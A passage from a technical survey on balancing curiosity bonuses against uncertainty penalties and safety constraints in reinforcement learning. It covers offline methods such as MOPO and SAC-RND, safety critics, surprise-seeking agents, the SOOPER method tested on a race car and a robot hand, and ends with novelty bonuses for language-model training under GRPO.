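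MOPO scored higher than MBPO on 11 of the 12 logs, with an average of 36.7 compared with 23.5. The exception was the medium-expert log for Hopper, a one-legged robot, where MOPO scored 23.7 and MBPO scored 56.0. An agent that imitated this log scored 111.9. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) notes that MOPO often fails to reach expert level even when the data include expert behaviour.

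Two further tasks required behaviour that the logs did not contain. In one, a two-legged robot called HalfCheetah had to jump, but its log came from policies trained only to run. MOPO earned an average return of 4,017, compared with 2,971 for MBPO and 1,809 for the best recorded episode. In the other, a four-legged robot had to run at an angle of 30 degrees to the direction in its log. MOPO earned 2,531, compared with 14 for MBPO and 2,312 for the best recorded episode. An agent trained with the penalty can therefore still move beyond its data where the model's predictions seem reliable.

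Yu and colleagues also replaced the estimated penalty with the model's true error, read from the simulator. This did only slightly better than most of the estimated penalties, which suggests that MOPO's gains come from avoiding model errors. Hopper episodes end when the robot falls, so a higher score may partly reflect fewer falls, but Yu and colleagues report only returns. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) has since adapted MOPO to PPO for real robots, with a penalty on epistemic uncertainty.

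### Which penalty to use, and how much

Lu and colleagues tested whether six penalties would detect an agent exploiting its model. They trained policies in the model without a penalty and selected those whose return the model overestimated most. They then replayed the imagined steps in the real simulator and checked whether each penalty was high where the model's error was large. The table gives rank correlations, where 1 means the penalty and the error rank the steps in the same order and 0 means the two rankings are uncorrelated.

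| Penalty | HalfCheetah | Hopper |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble standard deviation | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| Largest gap between two members | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| Largest predicted noise (MOPO) | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| Variance of the log-probabilities that members assign | 0.04 | 0.50 |
| Divergence of one member from the rest | −0.02 | 0.22 |

The last two penalties would give a HalfCheetah agent almost no warning. Even the best penalty did worse on these HalfCheetah steps than on ordinary unfamiliar data from other policies, where its correlation was 0.82. This is a serious weakness because the errors on these steps are the ones the penalty has to catch.

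The best weight also varied greatly. Yu and colleagues had tried only λ = 1 and λ = 5. Lu and colleagues searched automatically over the weight, the type of penalty, the number of models and the length of the imagined runs, and found that the best weights for the 12 logs ranged from 0.21 to 39. The tuned agents scored 65.2 on average, compared with 34.2 for MOPO in the same code.

The search also gives reason to doubt that too much caution caused MOPO's failure on the Hopper medium-expert log. The best configuration for that log scored 105.8, using MOPO's own type of penalty with a weight of 39 and imagined runs of 43 steps. Because the search changed several settings at once, its results don't show how much of the improvement came from the weight.

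Finding the setting that works takes trial runs in the real environment, which offline learning is meant to avoid. Lu and colleagues also tried a version that adjusts λ automatically during training and uses the same settings for every log. It averaged 49.0, still well above MOPO.

*Fighting Uncertainty with Gradients* (2023) describes the two extremes of the penalty weight. With a weight of zero, the agent relies entirely on its model and exploits the model's errors. With an infinite weight, it ignores the task and stays near its data. If an expert recorded the data, this amounts to imitating the expert, which may be safe. But an agent trained on a reckless driver's data would drive recklessly even at this most cautious setting.

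### Penalising the value of unfamiliar actions

Rezaeifar and colleagues subtract the penalty from the estimated value of the next action. Subtracting it from the reward would have almost no effect because their agent trains only on recorded actions (see the theory section). MOPO can subtract its penalty from the reward because its agent also trains on imagined steps, which include unfamiliar actions.

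Where the penalty is applied matters less if it measures uncertainty about value. *False Correlation Reduction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) compared penalising the current action, the next action or both, and found similar scores. An action's value includes the value of whatever follows it, so uncertainty about the next action already raises the penalty on the current one.

Rezaeifar and colleagues compared their method with conservative Q-learning (CQL), which lowers the estimated values of unrecorded actions without measuring uncertainty. On the walking and running tasks, their agents averaged 50.3 and CQL 52.3. On tasks with a simulated hand, such as hammering a nail or spinning a pen, their agents averaged 42.6 and CQL 40.3. Scores varied by about 8 points between runs, so neither difference is strong evidence that one method is better. When trained on logs recorded by human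 operators, their agents scored 59.2 at spinning the pen but about zero on the other three hand tasks.

An earlier team had rejected random network distillation (RND) as a penalty because its error barely differed between recorded and unrecorded actions. Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues (2023) repeated the test in *Anti-Exploration by Random Network Distillation* and found that RND separated the two kinds of action about as well as an ensemble of 25 value networks. In the earlier team's published code, the predictor network had two fewer layers than the target network it had to copy, which might explain the different results. Nikulin and colleagues could not confirm this because the earlier paper did not list its final RND settings.

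Agents with a simple RND penalty still scored worse than CQL. To find out why, Nikulin and colleagues removed the value estimates and trained the policy mainly to minimise the penalty. Since recorded actions have the lowest penalty, the policy should have learned to copy them, but with most network designs it did not. In a small example with two-dimensional actions, following the slope of the penalty led towards the recorded actions only when the policy was already close to them, so a policy that started further away would not learn to copy them.

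The solution was to change how the target network combines the state and action. It now uses the state to rescale and shift the features it computes from the action, instead of joining the two inputs into one list. The slope then pointed the right way everywhere in the example, and the policy learned to copy the recorded actions. A good penalty therefore has to both detect unfamiliar actions and give the policy a usable direction back to familiar ones.

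The table compares the resulting method, SAC-RND, with others on D4RL. SAC-RND adds the penalty to soft actor-critic (SAC), an ordinary learning algorithm. The ensemble methods are EDAC for the walking and running tasks and MSG for the mazes.

| Method | Walking and running, 18 logs | Mazes, 6 logs |
|---|---|---|
| SAC, no penalty | 16.2 | 0.0 |
| CQL | 73.6 | 50.6 |
| SAC-RND | 85.2 | 76.6 |
| Ensemble method | 85.2 | 83.6 |

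SAC-RND matched EDAC, which can need up to 50 value networks, but did worse than MSG in the mazes. These averages can't be compared with the 50.3 that Rezaeifar and colleagues reported, because they used a different set of logs.

A penalty adds less when the agent has other safeguards. In *Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Anti-Exploration*, Srinivasan and Knottenbelt (2024) trained an agent in a learned model and kept its policy close to the recorded actions. A separate network rated each imagined step from 0 to 1 for similarity to the data. The imagined run stopped when the product of the ratings fell below 0.95, so three steps rated 0.98 each would end it. Removing the value penalty while keeping these safeguards lowered the total score over 12 logs by 12.5%, though scores on two of the random logs rose.

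Their experiments also show that too much caution can hurt performance. One setting controls the strength of both the value penalty and the pull towards recorded actions. Doubling it lowered scores on the medium-expert logs by 22.9% for an agent that learned only from the log, and by 7.1% for one that also learned from imagined runs. Reducing it to a tenth of the standard value substantially hurt both agents. Upadhyay's more recent hopping robot, described earlier, also did far worse with a lower confidence bound.

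### Counting violations while the agent learns

Many reinforcement learning methods train a safety critic, a network that predicts the total future harm from an action, such as harm from hitting obstacles. The agent maximises predicted reward minus a weight times predicted harm, and the weight rises whenever the actual harm exceeds a set limit. A conservative safety critic is designed to overestimate harm. This can make safe and dangerous places look almost equally bad, so the agent can't tell which way to move to reduce its risk.

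Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues (2025), in *Safe But Not Sorry*, introduced the Uncertain Safety Critic (USC), which concentrates the overestimation where the critic is unsure or predicts a high cost. For each sample, they estimate an uncertainty u, which is high when few similar samples support the prediction. The strength of the upward push on cost is

log(1 + u) × (2 if the predicted cost is above average, otherwise 1)

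Uncertainty here raises the predicted cost of an action, much like the pessimistic cost constraint in the theory section, and is not subtracted from the task reward. The strength of this effect is zero at u = 0 and about 0.69 at u = 1, or 1.39 if the predicted cost is above average.

USC also tries to reduce the uncertainty. It takes the most uncertain samples, estimates a cost for each from its nearest neighbours, and trains the critic towards these estimates in small steps. This assumes that cost changes smoothly, so averaging could hide a small hazard surrounded by safe samples. While the agent acts, the critic checks each proposed action. If the predicted cost is too high, the agent generates random variations of the action and takes the one with the lowest predicted cost.

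Bethell and colleagues tested USC on six simulated tasks, with five training runs of each method. In four tasks, a car had to reach a goal or press the right button without touching hazards. In the other two tasks, a robot arm had to reach a target smoothly and HalfCheetah had to run under a speed limit. The table shows the results for the easier button task, which had a cost budget of 5. The last two columns come from ten test runs after training.

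| Method | Reward in training | Cost in training | Cost after training | Success after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety mechanism | 6.20 | 9.50 | 71.4 | 90% |
| Adaptive cost penalty (PID-Lag) | 2.49 | 4.50 | 0 | 0% |
| Ordinary safety critic | 5.12 | 5.96 | 0 | 50% |
| Conservative safety critic | 5.48 | 5.57 | 7.9 | 70% |
| USC | 6.38 | 6.02 | 15.9 | 100% |

In the headline result, USC had about 40% fewer violations than an agent with no safety mechanism (6.02 against 9.50 in this task) and earned slightly more reward. The ordinary safety critic had almost the same training cost as USC, so most of the reduction came from having a critic. USC's reward was 25% higher than the ordinary critic's. On the harder button task, USC earned about three times the ordinary critic's reward (7.69 against 2.48) but had a higher cost (6.32 against 4.04).

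In the other four tasks, USC's training cost was slightly lower than the ordinary critic's or about the same. Compared with using no safety mechanism, USC reduced cost by between 6% in one goal task and 99% in HalfCheetah, where reward also fell by about a third. USC met its average cost budget in only two of the six tasks.

The agents with zero cost after training were excessively cautious. The PID-Lag agent never touched a hazard in either button task, but it also never pressed the right button. The ordinary critic did the same in the harder task. These methods penalise predicted cost, not uncertainty, so the results aren't direct evidence about uncertainty penalties.

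USC always completed the button tasks after training, but its cost was around three times the budget in those tasks and four times the budget in the harder goal task. These estimates are rough because they come from only ten test runs, and the costs varied widely between runs.

Reducing uncertainty, as well as reacting to it, seems to have mattered. Without the step that fills in uncertain costs from neighbouring samples, USC's training cost on the harder button task rose from 6.32 to 8.02, with similar reward. The full method also predicted the edges of hazards more accurately. On the harder goal task, the error in its cost gradients was 0.10, against 0.58 for the ordinary critic and 1.95 for the conservative one. USC took up to twice as long to train as the other methods. USC's designers ran all these tests themselves.

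### Agents that avoid surprise

Some agents have no task reward and learn only by avoiding surprise. Glen Berseth and colleagues introduced the best-known version, surprise minimising reinforcement learning (SMiRL), in 2021. Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues (2024), in *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, compared it with an agent that seeks surprise. The surprise-avoiding agent receives

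r = log p(s′)

where p(s′) is the probability of the new state, estimated from the states it has seen so far in the episode. In a grid game, the agent tracks how often each square has been occupied. If a square has been full 10% of the time, finding it empty gives a reward of log 0.9, or about −0.1, and finding it full gives log 0.1, or about −2.3. The surprise-seeking agent receives the same quantity with the opposite sign.

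Avoiding surprise works well where the world becomes disorderly unless the agent acts. In Tetris, blocks pile up in ever-changing patterns unless the agent clears rows, which keeps the board familiar. Over five runs, surprise-avoiding agents learned to survive consistently to the 200-step limit, and they learned better than agents trained on the game's own reward. Because a full board is the failure to avoid in Tetris, surviving longer is a gain in safety within the game.

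In an environment where little changes, the same reward encourages the agent to do nothing. In a fixed maze, the surprise-avoiding agent learned to stand still, because nothing around it changed and every new corridor would have been a surprise. It scored zero in the Atari game Freeway, where the player has to cross a busy road. Researchers call this the dark room problem, the opposite of the noisy-TV problem, because an agent rewarded only for avoiding surprise would stay in a dark room forever.

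Avoiding surprise can also lead to drastic action. In a third game, butterflies fly around at random, and the surprise-avoiding agent learned to catch them because this stopped them from moving. This happened to be the task, but the agent's reward for avoiding surprise would have been the same if the moving objects had been something the designer wanted to protect.

Hugessen and colleagues built an agent that chooses for itself whether to seek or avoid surprise. At the start of each episode it picks one of the two rewards, and at the end it scores the choice by

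f = |H − H_random| / H_random

where H is the entropy of the states it visited and H_random is the average entropy for an agent that acts at random. Suppose a random agent has an entropy of 10. If avoiding surprise lowers it to 4 and seeking surprise raises it to 12, the scores are 0.6 and 0.2, and the agent will mostly choose to avoid surprise. It also adds a count-based bonus for whichever choice it has tried less often, so it keeps checking both. Because each episode uses only one of the rewards, they can't cancel out as they would in a sum.

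The adaptive agent learned to seek surprise in the maze, where it found the goal, and to avoid surprise in Tetris, where it survived. On a large map with few butterflies, it learned to avoid surprise and caught more than half of them. When there were many butterflies, even a random agent caught many, so the adaptive agent could change its surroundings more by leaving the butterflies alone. It switched to seeking surprise and scored poorly. At intermediate densities, it alternated between seeking and avoiding surprise.

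It also did well in simplified versions of Freeway and Breakout. In simplified versions of Seaquest, Space Invaders and Asterix, agents trained on the task reward had about the same entropy as random agents, so control over entropy was a poor guide to playing well in these games. The rule measures how much the agent can change its surroundings, not whether the change is good. In a tidy room full of fragile objects, the rule might favour seeking surprise, because breaking things could change the room more than leaving them alone.

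## Experiments with curiosity and caution in one agent, in simulation and on robots

Most of the agents described so far had either a curiosity bonus or some form of caution, and the surprise-adaptive agents of Hugessen and colleagues switched between the two between episodes. A few teams have given one agent both at once. Their experiments are the most direct evidence on the reward blend, though most were run in simulation. The most detailed hardware results come from a robot hand and a small race car.

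### A planner with a bonus, a penalty and a safety term

RAZER, a planner that Vlastelica and colleagues first published in 2022, comes closest to the full combination of task reward, curiosity bonus and uncertainty penalty. It scores candidate action sequences on task cost, with a bonus for epistemic uncertainty, a penalty for aleatoric uncertainty and a safety term for likely violations. The weights on these terms affect only planning, so the team could change one and test again with the same learned model.

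The experiments compared RAZER with PETS, an earlier planner that uses the same kind of ensemble but scores a candidate only by its average cost over a set of simulated futures. This average can miss rare accidents. If a fall has a 5% chance, there is a 36% chance that none of 20 simulated futures contains one. The aleatoric penalty depends much less on which futures are sampled, because each network in the ensemble predicts how widely the outcome could vary.

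The main test was BridgeMaze, a simulated course in which a cube has to cross lava by one of three bridges. The middle bridge is the shortest, but random gusts can blow the cube off it. The lower bridge is longer and has no walls. The upper bridge has walls and is the longest.

The first experiment varied the weight on the epistemic bonus and measured coverage over five runs. With no bonus, PETS found the route over the lower bridge and kept to it, and its coverage stopped growing. RAZER covered more of the course as the weight rose to 0.05. Vlastelica and colleagues argue that the bonus must exclude aleatoric uncertainty, because the gusts would otherwise keep the agent at the middle bridge.

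The second experiment tested the aleatoric penalty. Both planners used the same model, trained on data that RAZER had collected with a bonus weight of 0.05, so any improvement came from the penalty and not from better data. Each setting had 50 runs. PETS reached the goal in 58% of runs. It sometimes tried the middle bridge and usually failed there when a strong gust came. With the penalty, success rose to as much as 96%. When the penalty weight was too large, the cube became so cautious that it moved slowly and earned less reward.

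The two experiments also suggest that curiosity may have made the planner without a penalty less safe by improving its knowledge of the course. When PETS collected its own data, it stayed away from the middle bridge. The data gathered with the curiosity bonus revealed a shortcut, which was dangerous for a planner that ignored the wind. The team did not report how often the cube fell into the lava during exploration, so the risk of collecting that data is unknown.

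The penalty also helped in two other simulations. In one, the running robot HalfCheetah was randomly disturbed above a certain speed. Without the penalty, it sped up, lost its balance and ended up slower than with it. In the other, a robot arm had to move a box across a table, and its grip was unreliable along part of the way. With the penalty, the arm slid the box through the unreliable area and lifted it only afterwards. It dropped the box in fewer than 20% of runs, even with considerable noise.

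Separate experiments tested the safety term. In one, HalfCheetah had to stay below a low virtual ceiling. RAZER rarely broke the height limit, whereas PETS broke it far more often, even though PETS received the same penalty for predicted violations. In another, a simulated four-legged robot had to lean forward without touching a fragile object. It almost always avoided the object but reached its target positions slightly less accurately. The safety in these tests came from a rule about a specified hazard, which was separate from the penalty for unpredictability.

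The penalty applies to anything unpredictable that the robot observes, harmful or not. Vlastelica and colleagues assume that unpredictable places are hard to control, and concede that this assumption is the most questionable part of measuring uncertainty in observations instead of in costs. They suggest combining the bonus with the safety term when a robot moves from simulation to the real world, but all their tests were in simulation. They tested the bonus and the penalty in separate experiments, so their results don't show how an agent behaves when the two conflict.

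### Information gain and empowerment among ice and lava

In *From Curiosity to Competence*, Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu added two such rewards together. Their agent explored a simulated grid with no task reward. Lava killed the agent and ended the episode, and ice made its movements random. The agent started in a corner room whose exit ran between walls and lava. A larger area lay beyond, and the agent could reach it by an icy shortcut or a longer, reliable path.

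The reward combined empowerment with information gain about what each action does. The agent could move forward, turn left or turn right. On ordinary floor, these three actions led to three different states, so empowerment was log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. On ice it was lower because the agent had less control over where it ended up.

In this grid, empowerment acted like a penalty on both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Ice reduces empowerment by making the results of actions random, which is aleatoric uncertainty. Lack of data, the epistemic kind, also reduces it, because the agent calculates empowerment from its own model, which starts by treating every next state as equally likely. In a place the agent has never tried, the model therefore predicts the same outcomes for every action, and the calculated empowerment is zero. Empowerment is still not an uncertainty penalty, since it can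 be low in a perfectly predictable place, such as a locked cell.

Each agent ran for 10,000 steps, five times over. The results for the simpler agent, which stored its model as a table of counts, were clear:

- With information gain alone, it discovered the most states but died often. It kept returning to the ice to learn its random behaviour and slipped into the lava.
- With empowerment alone, it stayed where it started and never died.
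- With the sum of the two, it explored most of the grid and avoided the ice once it had recognised it as uncontrollable. It had the best ratio of discoveries to deaths.

Information gain should eventually fade on ice, because the agent can learn the probabilities. But this takes many visits, while a cell where moves always work takes only one. Near lava, the extra visits are deadly. Adding empowerment changed the ranking of icy and reliable cells, much as separate weights changed the ranking of the delivery drone's three routes.

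The ratio of discoveries to deaths suits a simulated agent that can start again, but it would be the wrong measure for an irreplaceable robot because it lets new states make up for deaths. By the number of deaths alone, the agent that stayed in its corner was the safest. The sum used equal weights, and the team did not look for better ones, but they propose adjusting the weights to the environment as future work.

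A second agent, built on DreamerV3, learns its own description of the world from images. After a million steps, the versions with both rewards showed a similar but smaller advantage. With empowerment alone, the agent now explored the whole corner room but still did not leave it.

The effect may be weaker because this agent measures information gain by comparing its prediction of the next state with its estimate after seeing the new image. In a random world, the prediction and the estimate keep differing no matter how much the agent has learned, so the bonus acts like a reward for surprise. In one environment with randomly moving walls, the agent with this bonus watched the walls and rarely reached the goal.

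Mantiuk and colleagues also tested whether such exploration prepares an agent for a later task. They trained the DreamerV3 agents without a task reward in four kinds of grid, either harmful or harmless and either predictable or random. They then gave the agents a task reward in new grids of the same kind. Novelty and information gain worked best in predictable grids, and empowerment worked best in random ones. The combinations generally did at least as well as either part alone. This modestly favours using a combination when the designer doesn't know which kind of environment the agent will face.

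### A robot hand that is curious about impacts

A penalty can also stop an agent from learning anything. Huang, Zambelli and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Gentle Object Manipulation with Curiosity-Driven Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a five-fingered robot hand to press a block with a force of more than 5 newtons (N), roughly the weight of half a litre of water. They wanted the hand to do this gently, so they penalised impact, meaning an increase in force from one step to the next:

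m = max(0, force now − force one step earlier)

penalty = m / (1 + e^(−2(m − 2)))

The penalty is almost zero for small impacts and rises to nearly the full size of the impact for large ones. For a single fingertip, an increase of 1 N adds a penalty of about 0.12, and an increase of 5 N adds about 5. A hand that builds up to 5 N in five equal steps therefore receives a total penalty of about 0.6, which is less than the task reward of 1, so its net reward is positive. A hand that strikes the block with the full force in one step receives a net reward of about −4.

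An agent that has not yet learned to be gentle mostly incurs impact penalties before it finds the task reward. It can avoid these penalties completely by touching nothing, and in simulation, agents trained on task reward and the impact penalty reliably learned to do so.

Huang and colleagues first tried to correct this with an ordinary surprise bonus for unexpected movements of the hand or changes in touch. It made the hand explore unusual poses, with little touching. They then trained an ensemble of five networks to predict the impact penalty itself and rewarded the agent when the penalty was not what the ensemble expected. The sum of this bonus and the penalty came to

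A × surprise − (1 − A) × penalty

Here A is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how acceptable the penalty is, close to 1 for small penalties and close to 0 for large ones. Suppose a 1 N touch and a 5 N blow both have a surprise value of 1. With one of the settings the team used, the touch has an A of about 0.98 and a net reward of about +0.97, while the blow has an A of about 0.002 and a net reward of about −5. Without A, a large enough surprise could have offset the penalty for a violent impact.

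The bonus therefore cancels the penalty for soft contact but not for hard contact. Cancellation was a fault in the theory section because a single measure of uncertainty served as both bonus and penalty. Here the penalty depends on force and the bonus on the agent's uncertainty about force, so the designer can choose how hard contact must be before the penalty outweighs the bonus.

The team tested the combinations on an ordinary block and a fragile one. An impact above 3 N "broke" the fragile block and ended the episode with a reward of −0.5, while success gave a reward of 5. The table gives the results in simulation, with five runs of each method.

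| Training reward | Ordinary block | Fragile block |
|---|---|---|
| Task only | Learned quickly, with hard impacts | Did not learn |
| Task and impact penalty | Avoided all contact | Did better than with task reward alone |
| Task, penalty and surprise about movement | Avoided contact | Learned more slowly than with surprise about the penalty |
| Task, penalty and surprise about the penalty | Learned as quickly as with task reward alone, with low impacts | Learned fastest |

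The impact penalty can prevent exploration in some tasks, but it guided exploration when the block was fragile. An agent with only the task reward broke the block a few times and learned to treat any contact as bad. The penalty helped because it distinguished a gentle touch from a rough one.

In a separate simulation with no task reward, agents with only the surprise bonus typically reached a maximum impact of 5 to 15 N per episode during training. Adding the impact penalty reduced the maximum to between 0 and 5 N with either kind of surprise. The kind of surprise determined whether the hand touched the block much at all.

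Huang and colleagues then repeated both tasks on a physical Shadow Dexterous Hand, which is driven by tendons and wears out with rough use. They ran each method three times for 25,000 steps, or about 21 minutes of movement at 20 steps a second. The agent rewarded for surprise about the penalty learned to press the ordinary block sooner than the others and with lower impacts. It also succeeded most consistently on the fragile block. The hand again failed to learn to press the ordinary block when trained with the impact penalty alone or with the penalty and a reward for surprise about movement.

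This is the clearest hardware evidence for a summed reward, because the physical trials included versions with parts of the sum removed, and there was no separate constraint that could explain the results. The evidence is still limited to one short movement and three runs, and the comparison of impacts on the physical hand counts only successful episodes. The caution also came from a penalty for a known kind of harm that the hand's touch sensors could measure, not from a penalty for uncertainty.

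### Optimistic exploration under a risk limit

Newer methods limit harm with a constraint and use uncertainty mainly to explore. McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues (2025) introduced one such method, ORAC, in *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. It limits the average harm over the worst episodes rather than over all episodes.

The simulated maze shows the difference between limiting the average cost over all episodes and limiting the average over the worst 5%. The short route to the goal passes a guard post and has a cost of 2 if the guard is away and 20 if the guard is there. The agent can't see the guard in advance. The long route always has a cost of 4, and the limit is 5. If the guard is present in 15% of episodes, the short route has an average cost of 0.85 × 2 + 0.15 × 20 = 4.7, which is within the limit. In the worst 5% of episodes, however, its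 cost is 20, so an agent that limits the average over those episodes has to take the long route.

An existing method with this limit, WCSAC, often took neither route. McCarthy and colleagues think that it overestimated the cost of the long route and explored too little to correct the mistake. ORAC keeps the learning method of WCSAC but collects data with a separate, more optimistic policy. At each step it shifts the proposed action towards a higher value of

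(reward estimate + β_R × disagreement) − weight × (cost estimate − β_C × disagreement)

The agent's uncertainty about reward and cost is measured by the disagreement among separately trained networks. While exploring, the agent treats an uncertain place as more rewarding and less harmful than its average estimates suggest. The weight on cost rises when the optimistic cost estimate is above the limit and falls when it is below. The optimistic adjustment shrinks to zero during training, and the final policy acts without it.

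Over ten runs with a 15% chance of a guard, ORAC learned the long route every time and WCSAC learned it in 60% of runs. With a 10% chance, ORAC learned it in 80% of runs and WCSAC in 30%. A method that limited only average cost always took the short route. Here the constraint determined which route was acceptable, and optimism helped the agent find it. The designers had also placed a small extra reward in one corner of the maze to encourage the agents to explore the long route.

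The advantage was smaller in two standard simulated tasks, reaching a goal and pressing the right button. Agents had to keep the average cost of the worst half of episodes below 10. The table gives averages over ten runs.

| Method | Goal task: reward | Goal task: cost in worst half | Button task: reward | Button task: cost in worst half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on average cost only | 35.1 | 25.4 | 14.6 | 29.4 |
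| WCSAC | 33.8 | 8.7 | 14.2 | 11.9 |
| ORAC | 34.2 | 8.9 | 13.9 | 9.6 |

Most of the reduction in cost came with the limit on bad episodes, which WCSAC already has. The differences between ORAC and WCSAC are smaller than the typical variation between runs. ORAC met the limit in the button task, but only with the right amount of optimism. The team also tried two other values of β_R and two of β_C there, with four runs each, and all four settings exceeded the limit, with costs between 10.3 and 14.3.

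In a simulated building that had to stay comfortable through power cuts, ORAC achieved a reward of −1,299, compared with −1,418 for WCSAC, and both kept within the cost limit. McCarthy and colleagues say that ORAC aims for a safe final policy and does not guarantee safe exploration. An agent that assumes unknown costs are low will sometimes incur high ones, so this would be a poor way to train a physical robot.

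### Optimism about reward, pessimism about harm

SOOPER, the method of Wendl and colleagues, makes the opposite assumption about harm. An ensemble learns a simulator of the environment, and σ is the disagreement among its predictions of the next state. The same σ then appears in two places:

reward for planning = r_task + λ_b·σ

cost for safety checks = c + λ_p·σ

Suppose a route has an estimated cost of 6, a disagreement of 1 and a limit of 7. With a weight of 2 on the disagreement, ORAC's optimistic cost is 4, which is within the limit, while SOOPER's pessimistic cost is 8, which rules the route out. As with the cost constraint in the theory section, the bonus can't cancel the pessimism, although both use σ.

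SOOPER's safety check relies on a cautious policy that the designer supplies, trained in a simulator or on recorded data. Before each real action, SOOPER adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking the proposed action and then following the cautious policy. If the total reaches the limit, the cautious policy acts instead. For example, if the limit is 10 and the cost so far is 4, an action with a predicted future cost of 3 and an uncertainty penalty of 2 is allowed, because the total is 9. If the penalty were 4, the total would be 11 and the cautious policy would take over.

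Curiosity also makes more actions available. The best policy may at first look too dangerous only because the agent has little data about it. When the agent visits uncertain places that pass the check, it reduces σ, which lowers the pessimistic cost of going further. Wendl and colleagues therefore split the bonus weight in their theory into one part for finding reward and another for enlarging the set of policies that count as safe.

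They proved that, with high probability, SOOPER stays within the cost limit in every episode and its average shortfall in reward shrinks towards zero. The proof assumes that the cautious policy is safe, that the environment changes smoothly and that the uncertainty estimates are reliable. It also sets λ_p from quantities that a designer seldom knows, such as the noise level and a bound on the environment's complexity. In practice, they used an ensemble and tested different weights.

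In simulation, SOOPER stayed within the limit throughout training on all five main tasks, where the robot or car behaved differently from the simulator that had produced the cautious policy. It earned as much as or more than any other method that also met the limit. Several further simulations changed one part at a time:

- **Bonus.** In a task where a cart has to swing a pole upright, a bonus that was too small left the agent with too little exploration to enlarge its safe set. One that was too large cost it reward while it explored. The best weight lay in between, and the choice mattered less as training went on.
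- **Pessimism.** In the same task, higher values of λ_p kept the agent within the limit consistently without a large loss of performance. Lower values earned more reward.
- **Early endings.** In the learned simulator, an episode normally ends where the cautious policy would take over, and the agent receives a low estimate of what that policy would have earned. Without these endings, the agent got no signal that it was triggering the takeover, and its costs stayed high.
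- **Cautious policy.** When the new policy had to learn from scratch instead of starting from the cautious one, it failed to learn a harder version of a navigation task within 200 episodes.
- **Planner.** The team replaced the bonus-driven planner with an ordinary method for constrained training but kept the safety check. The agent still learned safely, though more slowly and with lower final performance.

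The last result gives the best indication of what each component contributed. The check and the cautious policy kept the agent safe, whichever planner proposed the actions. The bonus and the rest of the planner affected how quickly the agent improved and its final performance. With this division, a badly chosen bonus weight is also less dangerous than it would be in a single sum, because a high value wastes time but does not loosen the cost limit.

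### On a real race car

Wendl and colleagues then trained SOOPER on a physical remote-controlled race car, which had to reach a goal behind three tyres. The car received 60 commands a second, with delays in both its controls and its position measurements. Over five runs, it ended with about twice the reward of the cautious policy, which came from a simulator, and stayed within the cost limit throughout training. The cost depended on how much energy the car had when it hit a tyre, plus a penalty for leaving the arena, so the car could have hit a tyre and still stayed within the limit.

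A second hardware trial did not use the simulator-trained policy as a backup. Instead, the team recorded 25,000 steps of real driving, roughly ten minutes, and used MOPO to train a cautious policy on this log, penalising uncertainty in both the reward and the cost. Starting from that policy, SOOPER again improved in five runs on the car and stayed within the limit. The agent was penalised for uncertainty while it had only a fixed log, then rewarded for it once it could collect new data with a safety check in place. This matches the theoretical argument that the right sign for the uncertainty term depends on whether the agent can learn from its mistakes.

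The car trials show that the whole system can work on hardware, but not how much the curiosity bonus contributed, because the experiments that changed its weight were all in simulation. The experiments on the physical hand give better evidence about the effects of individual terms in a combined objective, and the car trials give better evidence about staying within a safety limit during training.

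*Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* trained a policy for ANYmal D, a four-legged robot, on offline data from an expert policy that followed speed commands. When the uncertainty penalty was too weak, the new policy relied too heavily on the learned model and failed catastrophically outside it. With a well-chosen penalty, reward in the model rose steadily while uncertainty stayed under control, and the policy performed well in the final test.

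*Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty for Efficient Offline World Model Training* (2026) reproduced this set-up and tested the policies in simulation. A stronger penalty kept the robot in more familiar states and narrowed the gap between imagined and simulated performance, but lowered the imagined task reward. Neither study gave the robot a curiosity bonus, so both tested only the effects of caution.

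### Replacing the bonus with a constraint

Several members of the SOOPER team have since questioned putting the bonus in the reward. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue that exploration bonuses need careful tuning and that inflating costs to account for uncertainty, as SOOPER does, can make an agent too conservative.

The SBSRL method turns both parts into constraints. The agent samples several models of the environment that fit its data, then looks for the policy with the highest task reward among those that stay within the cost limit in every model. Suppose the limit is 10 and five models predict costs of 2, 3, 4, 5 and 12 for a policy. The average is 5.2, but the agent rejects the policy because one plausible model predicts a violation. As the agent collects more data, the models' predictions converge and it can accept more policies.

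The second constraint requires each trajectory to pass through enough epistemic uncertainty to be informative. If the highest-reward policy already meets this requirement, the agent follows it without exploring further. A curiosity bonus, however, keeps rewarding uncertainty even when the task already provides enough new data.

For one class of models, Vignola and colleagues proved that the agent stays safe with high probability throughout learning and finds a nearly optimal policy in a finite number of episodes. The proof assumes an initial policy that is safe in every model the designer considers possible. It can also require a very large number of sampled models, although far fewer were enough in practice. The team reports safe and efficient learning in simulation and on a physical robot. The method removes β from the reward, but the designer still has to decide how much information each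 trajectory must provide.

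## Language-model training with novelty bonuses

Most research on novelty bonuses for language models uses reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the model's answers. The model writes several answers to each problem, the program marks them right or wrong, and training makes the right ones more likely. A common algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), scores each answer against the others in its group:

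A = (r − average r in the group) / (standard deviation of r in the group)

Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and two of eight answers are right. The right answers then score about 1.7 and the wrong ones about −0.6. If all eight answers are right or all eight are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

Models trained this way tend to lose diversity because training can reinforce only the solutions they write. Suppose a model solves a problem by a familiar method in 30% of attempts and by an unusual one in 1%. The unusual method appears in only about 8% of groups of eight attempts, so nearly all the reinforcement goes to the familiar method and the unusual one becomes rarer. Accuracy on a single attempt rises, but further attempts add less. Given hundreds of attempts, the trained model may solve fewer problems than the original.

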